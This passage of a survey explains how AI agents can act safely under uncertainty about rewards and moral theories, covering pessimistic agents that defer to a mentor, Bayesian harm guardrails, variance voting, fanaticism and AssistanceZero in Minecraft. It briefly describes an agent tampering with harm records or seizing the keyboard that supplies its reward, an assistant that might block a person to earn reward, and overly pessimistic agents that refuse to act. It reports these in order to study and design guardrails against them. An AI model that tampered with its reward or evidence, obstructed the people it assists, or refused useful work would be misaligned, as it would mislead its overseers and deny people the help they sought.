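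The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, we can define a second world-model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, no evidence can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If the second model is among those the agent considers, any plan that causes the event straight away has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

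With a high enough pessimism level, the twin probably always stays in the group. Cohen and Hutter prove that

P(the agent ever causes the event for the first time) ≤ (1 − pessimism level) ÷ prior probability of the twin

Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even know what it is. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If the twin has a prior of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a pessimism level of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which makes both the true model and its twin more probable. If the true model were then almost certain and the twin a thousandth as likely, a level of 99.999% would be enough.

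The proof assumes that the agent's hypothesis space contains the true world-model and, for every event we want the agent to avoid, the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. The guarantee covers only events that a program can detect within similar limits. Here a broad hypothesis space makes the agent safe, because without the twin the agent would have no reason to avoid the event.

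However, improvements have twins just as disasters do. Curing a disease for the first time has one, and so does painting a fence a new colour. Once the mentor has caused an event and the reward has not fallen to zero, the evidence rules out that event's twin and the agent is free to repeat the event.

### Bounds on the chance of harm

A designer can also leave the planning unchanged and add a separate check that blocks dangerous actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how such a guardrail should estimate the probability of harm when it doesn't know which theory of the world is right. They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is correct. If the guardrail averaged the members' estimates, the others could outweigh the correct member's warning. The highest estimate would be a safe upper bound, but it might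 come from a member who is much less credible than the rest.

Their simplest method picks the theory with the largest value of

P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

and uses that theory's probability of harm. If the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable. From then on, the estimate is never too low. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its probability is no larger, so its estimate of harm must be at least as high.

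An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns does not produce data like that. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories kept. With α at 0.005, Rob would keep the lava candidate and drop the 0.1% one, while lowering α to 0.0005 would keep both.

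They prove that the true theory stays in the set forever, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

The proof uses the fact that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior does not rise on average. The chance that this posterior ever falls below δ times the theory's prior is therefore at most δ. This bound justifies the cutoff, but to set it the designer needs a lower bound on the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true.

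Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated machine with ten levers. Ten yes-or-no features describe each lever, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no weights determines its average reward. The machine explodes if any single reward is too high, which represents cases where profit conflicts with safety. An agent has up to 25 turns, and the episode ends early if the guardrail rejects every lever.

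Over 10,000 episodes, a low α made the guardrail reject almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. At values in between, the results were similar to those of a guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over all the theories. Sometimes the agent died less often and earned more with one guardrail, and sometimes with the other.

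There are 1,024 possible lists of weights, all equally likely at the start, so for δ = 5% the theorem would require α to be below about 0.00005. With α that low, the guardrail begins by considering all of them. At α = 0.01 it would begin with only 100, but could easily drop the true one.

The simplest method was about as conservative as a low α. Rob's example suggests why. Suppose the original candidate gives the dirt path a 0.01% chance of harm, and the 0.1% candidate makes harm certain. Multiplying each candidate's probability by its chance of harm gives about 0.0001 and 0.001, so the guardrail uses the unlikely candidate and treats harm on the dirt path as certain. It would reject the shortcut for a similar reason, leaving Rob no permitted route.

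Considering a broad set of theories can also help prevent tampering with the evidence. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with one about when the system records harm. The two make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records. A guardrail with a low enough α probably keeps both until then, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if either theory counts that as harm. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument, which they stress is informal, about an agent that might seize the keyboard on which people type its reward. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would also consider that its reward might depend on whether those people are satisfied.

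### Whether the agent ends up doing nothing

The main objection to pessimism over a broad hypothesis space is that almost any action scores badly under some candidate reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that Rob would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

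*CIVeX* (2026) describes a check for language agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as restarting a service or changing a database. The check considers several causal graphs, each a hypothesis about what affects what. It allows an action only if a cautious estimate of the action's benefit is at least zero under every graph. If the true graph is among them, the probability that the agent acts and does harm stays below a chosen limit. Adding graphs never weakens this guarantee, because the true graph alone is enough to block a harmful action. But each extra graph can also block a good action, and the guarantee does not prevent this, since even an agent that never acts satisfies it.

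To keep a pessimistic agent from doing nothing when every plan looks terrible, Cohen and Hutter have it hand the decision to a mentor. They prove that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. This is possible because the world-models it still considers come to make the same predictions about the results of its usual behaviour. It remains pessimistic only about things it hasn't tried.

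The agent can even do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at each step, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. More speculatively, Cohen and Hutter expect an agent with a pessimism level of 99% to outperform people on many tasks, because people often miss patterns that their observations make 99% certain.

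This is a good answer to the objection that pessimism must paralyse an agent, but it has two limitations. First, the results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how many times the agent asks for help before then, so a very pessimistic agent might depend on its mentor for a very long time. Second, the agent receives its reward after every action. If it watches its mentor walk along a dirt path and the reward is fine, it can rule out a model in which dirt is disastrous. A value learner like Rob never sees Alice's true reward, so it can rule out a reward function like that only with evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential.

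Another reply is to be less pessimistic. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail for a system that answers questions. It uses the system's overall estimate of harm, which is trained to match the average over the posterior, instead of the estimate of the most cautious theory. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).)

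Suppose we applied this to Rob, and the chance of harm if Rob stays where it is were 0.1%. The lava candidate raises the risk on the shortcut to about 1.1%, an increase of 2.4 in the log-odds. The candidate with a probability of 0.1% raises the risk on the dirt path to 0.2%, an increase of 0.7. Any threshold between 0.7 and 2.4 would allow Rob to take the dirt path but not the shortcut. An unlikely candidate still counts, but only in proportion to its probability, so it can't rule out an action by itself unless the threshold is very low.

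No one has built this design, and the 2024 experiment with levers comes closest to testing it. In that experiment, averaging did about as well as moderate pessimism, which gives some reason to prefer the simpler rule. But averaging gives up the protection that the cautious bounds were meant to provide when most of the posterior weight is on theories that disagree with the correct one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety argument is relative to the posterior, and that the data may not contain enough information to recognise every hazard.

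They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, and say that cases where it carries its own risks need a separate analysis. Rob can safely stop in front of the lava, but a car that stops on a motorway because it doesn't recognise the road surface may cause an accident.

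## Unlikely hypotheses with very large stakes

A guardrail that averages the probability of harm is averaging numbers that can't exceed one, but rewards have no upper limit. Suppose a robot gives 99% probability to a reward function under which action A is better than action B by 1, and 1% to another under which B is better by 200. The expected advantage of A is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and that of B is 0.01 × 200 = 2, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes B. When two candidate reward functions disagree, the unlikely one determines the choice if the ratio of its stakes to the other's (here 200) is greater than the odds against it (here 99). The worst-case rule ignores those odds, but the expected-reward rule leads to the same action if the stakes are large enough.

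It is sometimes sensible to let an unlikely hypothesis with very large stakes decide what to do. Someone who is 99% sure that a mushroom is edible should still leave it alone, because being poisoned is far worse than missing a mouthful of food. But in that case we know roughly how the two outcomes compare. A value learner needs a similar comparison between its hypotheses, and it has to get that from a source other than human behaviour.

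### Behaviour does not reveal the scale

As in the example of Ada's house and garden, a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits any positive multiple of their reward function, and a learner can infer only the product of β and the reward from a noisily rational person's mistakes. Suppose the unlikely candidate pairs its stake of 200 with a β of 0.005. It then predicts that the person will choose B about 73% of the time, as does a candidate with a stake of 1 and a β of 1. The person's choices therefore can't distinguish the two versions, but the robot takes B if the stake is 200 and A, by 0.99 to 0.01, if the stake is 1.

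Suppose the person then chooses A once, and the 99% candidate has a β of 1. The odds against the unlikely candidate rise from 99 to 269, above the stake of 200, so the robot switches to A. If the designer had instead written a stake of 2,000 and a β of 0.0005 for the unlikely candidate, the robot would still take B, and nothing the person does could show which stake was right.

Using a β of 1 for every candidate would let a single choice of A all but eliminate the candidate with a stake of 200, but it assumes that a unit of reward has the same effect on the person's choices under every candidate. That assumption is already a decision about how to compare their scales. Using the same β also gives no protection if the large stakes concern a situation the person has never faced.

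Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) encountered the scale problem in *MORAL*, which combines reward functions learned from different experts. The agent asks a person to compare pairs of behaviours and uses the answers to update a distribution over the weight on each reward function. The weights are bounded but the rewards are not, so if one reward function uses large numbers, a single answer can eliminate much of the distribution. *MORAL* therefore divides each reward function by the size of the total reward that an imitator of its expert would collect. In one simulated test, the agent had a reward for standing by a fire extinguisher and a learned reward for rescuing people. After 25 comparisons, it had learned to rescue everyone and spend the remaining time at the extinguisher.

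Comparisons work here because one person cares about both things and can say how they trade off. They help less when only one of the candidate reward functions is true, because nobody can report from experience how much a reward function they hold matters compared with one they don't.

### Two moral theories and a trolley

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents for a designer who doesn't know which moral theory is right. Each theory i has a choice-worthiness function Wᵢ, which scores actions as a reward function does, and a credence Cᵢ, which is the probability that the theory is correct. The designer fixes the credences, so these agents don't learn values from people. The obvious approach is the expected-reward rule, with a credence-weighted sum as the reward:

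R(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ × Wᵢ(s, a, s′)

The environments are small grids based on the trolley problem. In the simplest, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Under utilitarianism, all harm counts, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under deontology, as defined here, only harm that the agent causes counts, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. During training, X varied between 1 and 10.

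The size of deontology's −1 score for diverting the trolley is arbitrary. A score of −10 represents the same preferences, but when Ecoffet and Lehman used it, the agent stopped diverting the trolley in many cases. They therefore looked for rules that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever units its scores are in.

In Nash voting, a separate neural network acts for each theory. Each network has a fixed budget of votes for the whole episode and can cast them for or against any action. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. The networks train against each other. Each learned to use its whole budget on the action its theory preferred, so the theory with the higher credence won whether X was 2 or 10. When an episode contained two trolley problems, with the stakes of the second unknown, the networks saved votes if little was at stake in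 the first.

Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In another grid, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley (−1 for utilitarianism, −4 for deontology), divert it towards two people (−2 and −1), or do nothing (−X and 0). When X is large, diverting is fairly good under both theories, but because it was not the best option under either, the agent almost never chose it.

Variance voting removes the tactics by making the votes match the theories' scores. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the total choice-worthiness under theory i if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its actual policy. Write μᵢ(s) for the average of Qᵢ over the k actions available in that state. The spread of the theory's scores is

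σᵢ² = average over states of (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²

where the average covers the states that the agent encounters. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) ÷ σᵢ

Multiplying a theory's scores by ten also multiplies σᵢ by ten, so the units cancel. A tiny constant in the denominator avoids dividing by zero. Computing Qᵢ under the agent's actual policy matters. In a grid where the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man, Ecoffet and Lehman also tried ordinary Q-learning, which scores each action as if the agent would follow that theory alone from then on. The agent often told the lie and then didn't push, which achieved nothing of value under either theory.

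With variance voting, the agent became more willing to divert the trolley as X rose, and it chose the compromise when the two credences were similar. Then Ecoffet and Lehman gave it a "doomsday" action, which scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Both theories rank it last and the agent never took it, but in many cases adding it switched the agent from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option the agent doesn't choose should not change its choice among the others.

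A simplified version with a single choice, where X is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, shows the size of these effects. Adding doomsday raises σ from 2.6 to 140 for utilitarianism, but only from 0.5 to 4.5 for deontology, so utilitarianism loses most of its influence over whether to divert the trolley. The table shows how high the agent's credence in utilitarianism must be for it to divert the trolley to save ten people.

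| Rule | Credence needed |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, deontology scores diverting at −1 | 10% |
| Weighted sum, deontology scores diverting at −10 | 53% |
| Nash voting | 50% |
| Variance voting, with either score | 37% |
| Variance voting, with doomsday available | 78% |

Deleting the doomsday action would solve this case, since no theory favours it. But if the designer adds a third theory that does, even with a tiny credence, they have to restore the action. That unlikely theory can then change what the agent does even if the agent never chooses doomsday.

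Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow proved that if a deterministic voting rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and never picks an option that every voter likes less than another, one voter must be a dictator. Choosing at random is not a good solution either. Suppose that at every step the agent picks a theory to follow at random, in proportion to its credence in each. If it has 0.1% credence in a theory under which the best action is to shut down the internet forever, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 steps.

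The experiments are small, with one training run per variant, and Nash voting often failed to stabilise. But the scale problem follows from the arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on these results. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) favours agents with several ethical reward functions, since each can represent a different moral reason. Keeping the functions separate only postpones the question of scale, because the agent still has to choose one action.

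### What counts as an equal say

Variance voting comes from philosophy. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that it is the best way to give equally credible theories equal influence when there is no fact about how their units compare.

They show why such facts can be hard to find by comparing utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. The theories agree that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, but this doesn't fix a common unit, because the exchange rate depends on who is saved. Suppose a drug gives a dying person nine more years of life, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. If the person is 16, the gain is 9 under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism. If the person is 64, the gains are 9 and about 0.54. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth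 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

One way to define an equal say is to treat each theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the decision, so a natural measure of a theory's influence is the distance from its point to the nearest point where all the scores are equal. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so theories have an equal say when their scores have equal variance.

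An older proposal by the philosopher Ted Lockhart instead gives every theory the same range from best to worst. Suppose Sophie has a 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong and that nothing else matters much, and a 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony. Equalising the ranges across all conceivable options makes a lie as bad as that outcome. Sophie should then refuse to lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%. Variance voting reduces the absolutist theory's influence because a theory that puts nearly all its options at two extremes has a large variance relative to its range.

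Variance depends on how one counts the options. In one of the book's examples, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two equivalent versions changes the variances to 59 and 66. Giving each option a size fixes this, because the two versions together then count for no more than the original. But someone has to choose the sizes, and also decide whether to include every conceivable option or only those available at the time. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the available ones, and accept that irrelevant alternatives will then sometimes matter.

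They do not recommend variance voting when theories can be compared. Suppose someone who cares more about family than strangers comes to think that everyone counts equally. This could mean that strangers matter as much as family always did, or that family matters only as much as strangers did. The two views rank every option identically, but more is at stake under the first, which the book calls an amplified version of the second. A value learner could never distinguish the two by observing behaviour, and variance voting would give both the same scale.

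### When the average does not exist

With finitely many candidate reward functions and finite rewards, the expected reward of an action always exists, even if it depends mostly on an unlikely candidate. With infinitely many candidates, it may not exist. Suppose candidate n has probability 2⁻ⁿ and gives some action a reward of size 3ⁿ, so that it contributes 1.5ⁿ to the expected reward. If all the rewards are positive, the contributions are 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the rewards are positive for odd n and negative for even n, the running total goes 1.5, −0.75, 2.6, −2.4, 5.2 and continues to swing more and more widely. Each new candidate changes the sign of the total, and so whether the action looks good or bad, even though it is less likely than any candidate before it.

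In this example, a prior that fell faster, such as one proportional to 4⁻ⁿ, would fix the problem. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a faster-falling prior does not help an agent that considers a broad enough range of hypotheses. The agent gives the environment a number as input and gets a number back. It considers every computable rule for turning inputs into outputs that fits what it has seen so far. The proof covers any prior that gives each rule a probability at least as large as some positive computable function of the rule's place in the list of programs. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any untried input is undefined.

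The proof has three steps. First, let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for an untried input k, ignoring programs that never finish. For any computable function f, B(x) is larger than f(x) infinitely often. Otherwise, some computable function F would always exceed B. But a program can look up its own position p in the list and output F(p), so B(p) is at least F(p).

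Second, each record-setting program has a partner that agrees with everything the agent has observed but, for input k, gives an output with utility at least as large as the record. One can compute the partner's position from the original program's, so the partner's probability also has a computable lower bound.

Third, the records grow so fast that they exceed one divided by this floor infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute terms of absolute value at least 1, so the sum cannot converge.

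*A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* tries to get around deBlanc's theorem with hypotheses whose stakes grow like 2ⁿ and whose probabilities are 3/4ⁿ, which keeps the expected utility at 3 or below. This fails because the theorem requires the agent to include every computable hypothesis that fits the data, not just a selection of well-behaved ones. One commenter warns against overselling the theorem, since it relies on assigning a minimum probability to each program before knowing whether the program ever finishes.

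*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the theorem to an agent that acts repeatedly and cares about its whole sequence of perceptions. If the agent's utility has no computable upper limit, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined, so the agent can't use expected utility to rank policies.

Both theorems concern an agent that knows its utility function but is uncertain about its environment. A value learner has the same problem if it considers every computable reward function, with no limit on the size of the rewards and a similar lower bound on the prior probabilities. Some of the programs that compute these functions will assign an action rewards that grow faster than the programs' probabilities shrink, and unless the evidence rules these programs out, the action's expected reward does not exist. A fully rational person's behaviour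 could never rule them out, because it would be the same if all the rewards were scaled up or down.

De Blanc's agent can't shrink its utilities without changing what it wants, but a value learner's designer can often divide each candidate reward function by its own largest reward without changing that candidate's preferences. This works if the candidate's rewards have a limit, as they must when there are finitely many outcomes, but not if they can grow without limit.

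When stakes are infinite, averaging over even a few candidates can fail to rank the options. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism and gives 1% to a theory that makes lying infinitely wrong, so lying has an expected value of minus infinity. But he should also give some small probability to a theory that makes it infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Both options then have an expected value of minus infinity, so comparing expected values can't rank them.

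In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extended AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, to utility functions other than a sum of rewards. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. Every continuous function on their space of infinite histories is bounded, so the result is consistent with de Blanc's.

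### Ways of limiting the stakes

The same difficulty appears in a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger without a weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay you many times over. However unlikely you think this is, a large enough promised benefit makes handing over the wallet the better bet. Fanaticism is the view that such bets are worth taking. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines it as the claim that, for any probability p above zero and any finite utility u, there is some U large enough that a chance p of U is better than u for certain.

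One way to avoid fanaticism is to bound utility. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a candidate reward function with a probability of 1% can never shift an expected reward by more than 0.01. The strongest objection is that decisions then depend on irrelevant facts about the past. Suppose the value of L billion happy lives is L ÷ (L + 1). If nobody has lived yet, creating a billion happy lives for certain is worth 0.5, and a 10% chance of creating an unlimited number is worth 0.1. If 99 billion happy people have already lived, the sure billion adds only about 0.0001 and the gamble adds 0.001, so the gamble is now better. The right choice would therefore depend on facts such as how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Partly for this reason, *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* treats bounded utility as somewhat plausible for a person's own interests but not for morality.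 A bound also rules out the correct reward function if people value each additional life equally.

Normalising the candidates, by variance or otherwise, removes the effect of arbitrary units, but it also removes real differences in stakes. MacAskill and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, this unlikely hypothesis would rightly have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. They argue that a moral theory should likewise count for more if more is at stake under it. This is a good objection to normalising when there is independent evidence about the stakes, but it has little force against a designer who normalises because the 200 in a candidate reward function was arbitrary.

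A designer can also choose a prior that falls faster than the stakes grow. For facts about the world, this looks like wishful thinking, because it makes a hypothesis improbable simply because a lot depends on it. If a hypothesis starts with odds of one in a billion only because it puts a billion lives at risk, it takes evidence favouring it by a billion to one to reach even odds. De Blanc's theorem also implies that no prior with a computable floor can fall fast enough to cover every computable hypothesis. The method is easier to defend for rewards, where a Gaussian prior already makes large values improbable. If the scale of the rewards is arbitrary, such a prior doesn't contradict any fact, but how quickly it falls can still determine what the agent does.

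The last option is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled threshold and admits that some arbitrariness remains. A more serious problem is that a tiny difference in probability can matter as much as a tiny probability. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, describes a choice like this one:

| Option | Better outcome | Worse outcome | Expected value |
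|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,000,001 with probability 49.9999% | 1 with probability 50.0001% | 500,000 |
| Fanatical | 1,000,000 with probability 50.0001% | 0 with probability 49.9999% | 500,001 |

Choosing the fanatical option means giving up a certain gain of 1 for an extra two-in-a-million chance of the prize. No outcome here is improbable, so a probability threshold wouldn't exclude any of them. Tarsney points out that real decisions, such as whether to vote or to spend money on preventing human extinction, usually have this form. Bounded utility doesn't reliably help either. If the utility curve is nearly flat around both outcomes, a small sure gain adds almost nothing to either, and a tiny shift in probability between them can outweigh it.

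Tarsney proves that no theory can rule out fanatical choices in general without giving up at least one of three principles: that preferences never run in a circle, that a clearly better option should be preferred (a minimal form of dominance), and that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. Tarsney suggests allowing incomplete preferences, so that an agent may rank neither the safe option nor the fanatical one above the other. A robot with incomplete preferences would still have to act, so it would need another rule for choosing between such options.

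## A Minecraft assistant with 10^400 possible goals

A hypothesis space can be enormous without containing any tail hypotheses. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The person can see a plan of the house, but the assistant has to work it out from what the person builds. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, and the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac has two. The Minecraft game has more than 10^400, but a correct block is worth the same under all of them, so an unlikely plan can't dominate the average.

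### Counting the houses

The game uses a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Houses leave a gap of one block on every side, so they fit into 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 locations. If any type could go anywhere, there would be 10^576 plans. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number on the order of 10^400 but don't show how they got it. Either way, nearly all of these arrangements would look like rubble. The plans in the game come from CraftAssist, a dataset other researchers collected by asking people to build any house they liked.

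The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), which is the smallest number of placements and breakages that would turn the current blocks s into the plan θ. At each step, the person and the assistant both receive

reward = d(blocks before, θ) − d(blocks after, θ)

A correct placement or breakage therefore earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability p, its expected reward for placing it is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above one half. An assistant that thought all ten types equally likely at an empty location would expect to lose 0.8 by placing any of them.

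The edit distance is a sum over locations, so to calculate the expected reward for placing a stone block somewhere, the assistant needs only the ten probabilities for that location. The same shortcut let the cup-carrying robot act on its average weights. Here there are 11,000 features, one for each combination of block type and location.

Without some shortcut of this kind, a large set of goals is intractable. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that repeat many times. The algorithms' running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions, which is useful when there are few possible hidden states but not when the hidden state is one of 10^400 house plans.

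### Predicting blocks instead of listing plans

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess on its own by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and can check who has won. The Minecraft assistant isn't given the person's next action or the correct blocks, so its network has to predict both.

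The network reads the history of the game so far and has four outputs, called heads:

- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next
- the probability of each action the assistant should consider
- the total reward to expect from here on

To choose an action, the assistant simulates what might happen next. In each simulation, it picks an action, draws a response from the predicted human actions, updates its predictions about the house based on that response, and adds up the expected rewards. During training, it runs 100 simulations per decision, using more of them on actions that look promising.

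The assistant trains with a simulated person, so the true plan is available afterwards to correct the first head. The network learns from many games what houses look like and how people build them. Nobody writes down a prior over houses, and the assistant never applies Bayes' rule explicitly.

Separate probabilities for each location don't capture how the blocks depend on each other. If a wall is equally likely to be all wood or all stone, the first head gives wood and stone 50% each at every location, the same as for a random mixture. The assistant can tell that the blocks match only after it sees one of them and recomputes the probabilities for the rest. This doesn't matter here, because the reward adds up block by block. If the person valued a house only if its walls matched, these probabilities would not be enough to calculate the expected reward.

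### Learning to build nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts behaviour directly in response to reward. An assistant trained with PPO could easily build a house when it was given the plan. The table shows its results without the plan, averaged over 1,000 games with a simulated person and houses not used in training.

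| Assistant | House completed | Person's placements and breakages | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Early in training, most placements are wrong, so the clearest signal in the rewards is against placing anything. The rewards are also noisy, since they depend on the person's actions as well as the assistant's. Trained with PPO, the assistant learned to build little or nothing, which is sensible for an agent that is very uncertain about the goal and hasn't yet learned to reduce that uncertainty.

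The best version of PPO received reward only for its own blocks, plus a training signal for choosing the right type. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it may gain by stopping the person from placing them first. When they also trained this version to predict the house plan, its share of the house fell to 2.8%, so predicting the goal did not help by itself. AssistanceZero uses its prediction to plan, and the planning matters mainly during training, since the finished network did just as well when it chose actions without search.

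AssistanceZero did need a memory. A version that saw only the current state of the grid made slightly more mistakes than correct moves.

### Why one correction was enough

In one game, which Laidlaw and colleagues show in a video, the assistant built the stone walls one block too high. The person broke a single block from the top row, and the assistant then helped break the others.

A small calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose the top row has eight blocks, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the row belongs there. If it doesn't belong, the person breaks one of the blocks half the time. If it does, they break one by mistake 2% of the time. After seeing a block broken, the assistant's probability for the row is

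(0.6 × 0.02) ÷ (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 6%

Breaking each of the other seven blocks now has an expected reward of about 0.9. If the assistant had treated the eight locations as independent, the other seven would have stayed at 60%, and the person would have had to break them all.

With a flat prior over every possible arrangement, all the locations would be independent. Each block the person placed would give no information about the other locations, so the assistant could watch almost the whole house being built without learning what to put in the next empty space. The assistant can help because real houses have level walls, repeated materials and roofs that continue the way they started. The number of possible goals is therefore a poor measure of how hard the learning problem was. The difficulty depends on how the prior distributes probability among them, as Rasmussen and Ghahramani argued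 about large statistical models.

A structured prior restricts the assistant in practice, even though it excludes no goal. The network gives every block a nonzero probability, so in principle someone could still teach it to build a giant teapot. But the network also learned its method of updating from houses. An exact Bayesian with a tiny prior on teapots would infer that goal after enough evidence, but a network trained without teapots is not guaranteed to.

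The experiments show that the assistant can help with a house it hasn't seen. They don't test whether it can recognise when someone isn't building a house, because the training and test houses come from the same dataset.

The possible goals also leave out any preference that isn't a layout of blocks. Someone who would rather build the roof themselves has a preference that no layout can express, and the assistant would misread their behaviour much as the robots that lacked a feature did. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove incentives for deception, but they did not measure deception. Their game also has no off switch, so it adds nothing to what the much smaller games showed about shutdown.

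### The simulated builder

The assistant learns what a person's actions mean from the simulated person it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. Two were reinforcement learners that pursued the plan more or less optimally, and one of these approximated the noisily rational human. Three imitated recordings of 18 games played by five real people. The other three combined imitation with planning.

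After ten minutes, real people building alone had completed 80% of their house. The noisily rational model had completed 99%, the best imitator 41%, and the combined model that Laidlaw and colleagues chose 75%. The two reinforcement learners also predicted real people's next actions very poorly, and the assistants trained with them were the least helpful when paired with the other models. The set of possible houses was the same every time, so an assistant could have the right goal in its hypothesis space and still do badly if it had an inaccurate model of how people build.

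Sixteen real people then tested the chosen AssistanceZero assistant. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7, and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

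The comparison with AssistanceZero is a little unfair to the imitation-trained assistant. That assistant had first learned to predict a simulated builder over 10,000 games, but it had only nine recorded games from which to learn how a human assistant behaves. More recordings might have narrowed the gap.

### Goals written as sentences

Most goals don't have a fixed format like a block layout does. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a language-model assistant could instead train on written descriptions of tasks. Other researchers have already built systems that use sentences as hypotheses. A sentence can express nearly any goal, but nobody can list all the sentences or assign ten probabilities to each part of one, so these systems use a language model to generate a short list of candidates and keep revising the list.

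*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the person has a changing set of goals and the reward is the number of goals the assistant satisfies. A shopper might begin by asking for cake ingredients and, after a few questions, add that they can't have dairy. The paper's system, GOOD, proposes new sets of goals after each round of conversation. To weigh them, it has a language model compare two sets at a time and pick the one that is more likely given the conversation. The winner gets two points and the loser gets two points against it. If the model rates both likely, each gets one point, and if it rates both unlikely, each gets one point against it.

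GOOD turns the points into an estimated win rate:

win rate = (points for + 1) ÷ (points for + points against + 2)

GOOD acts on a set if its estimated win rate is at least 85% and the uncertainty about that rate is small, and it drops a set that has lost too often. Three wins without a loss give a rate of 87.5% (7 ÷ 8), which is enough to act on. Three wins and one loss give 70%, so GOOD keeps talking.

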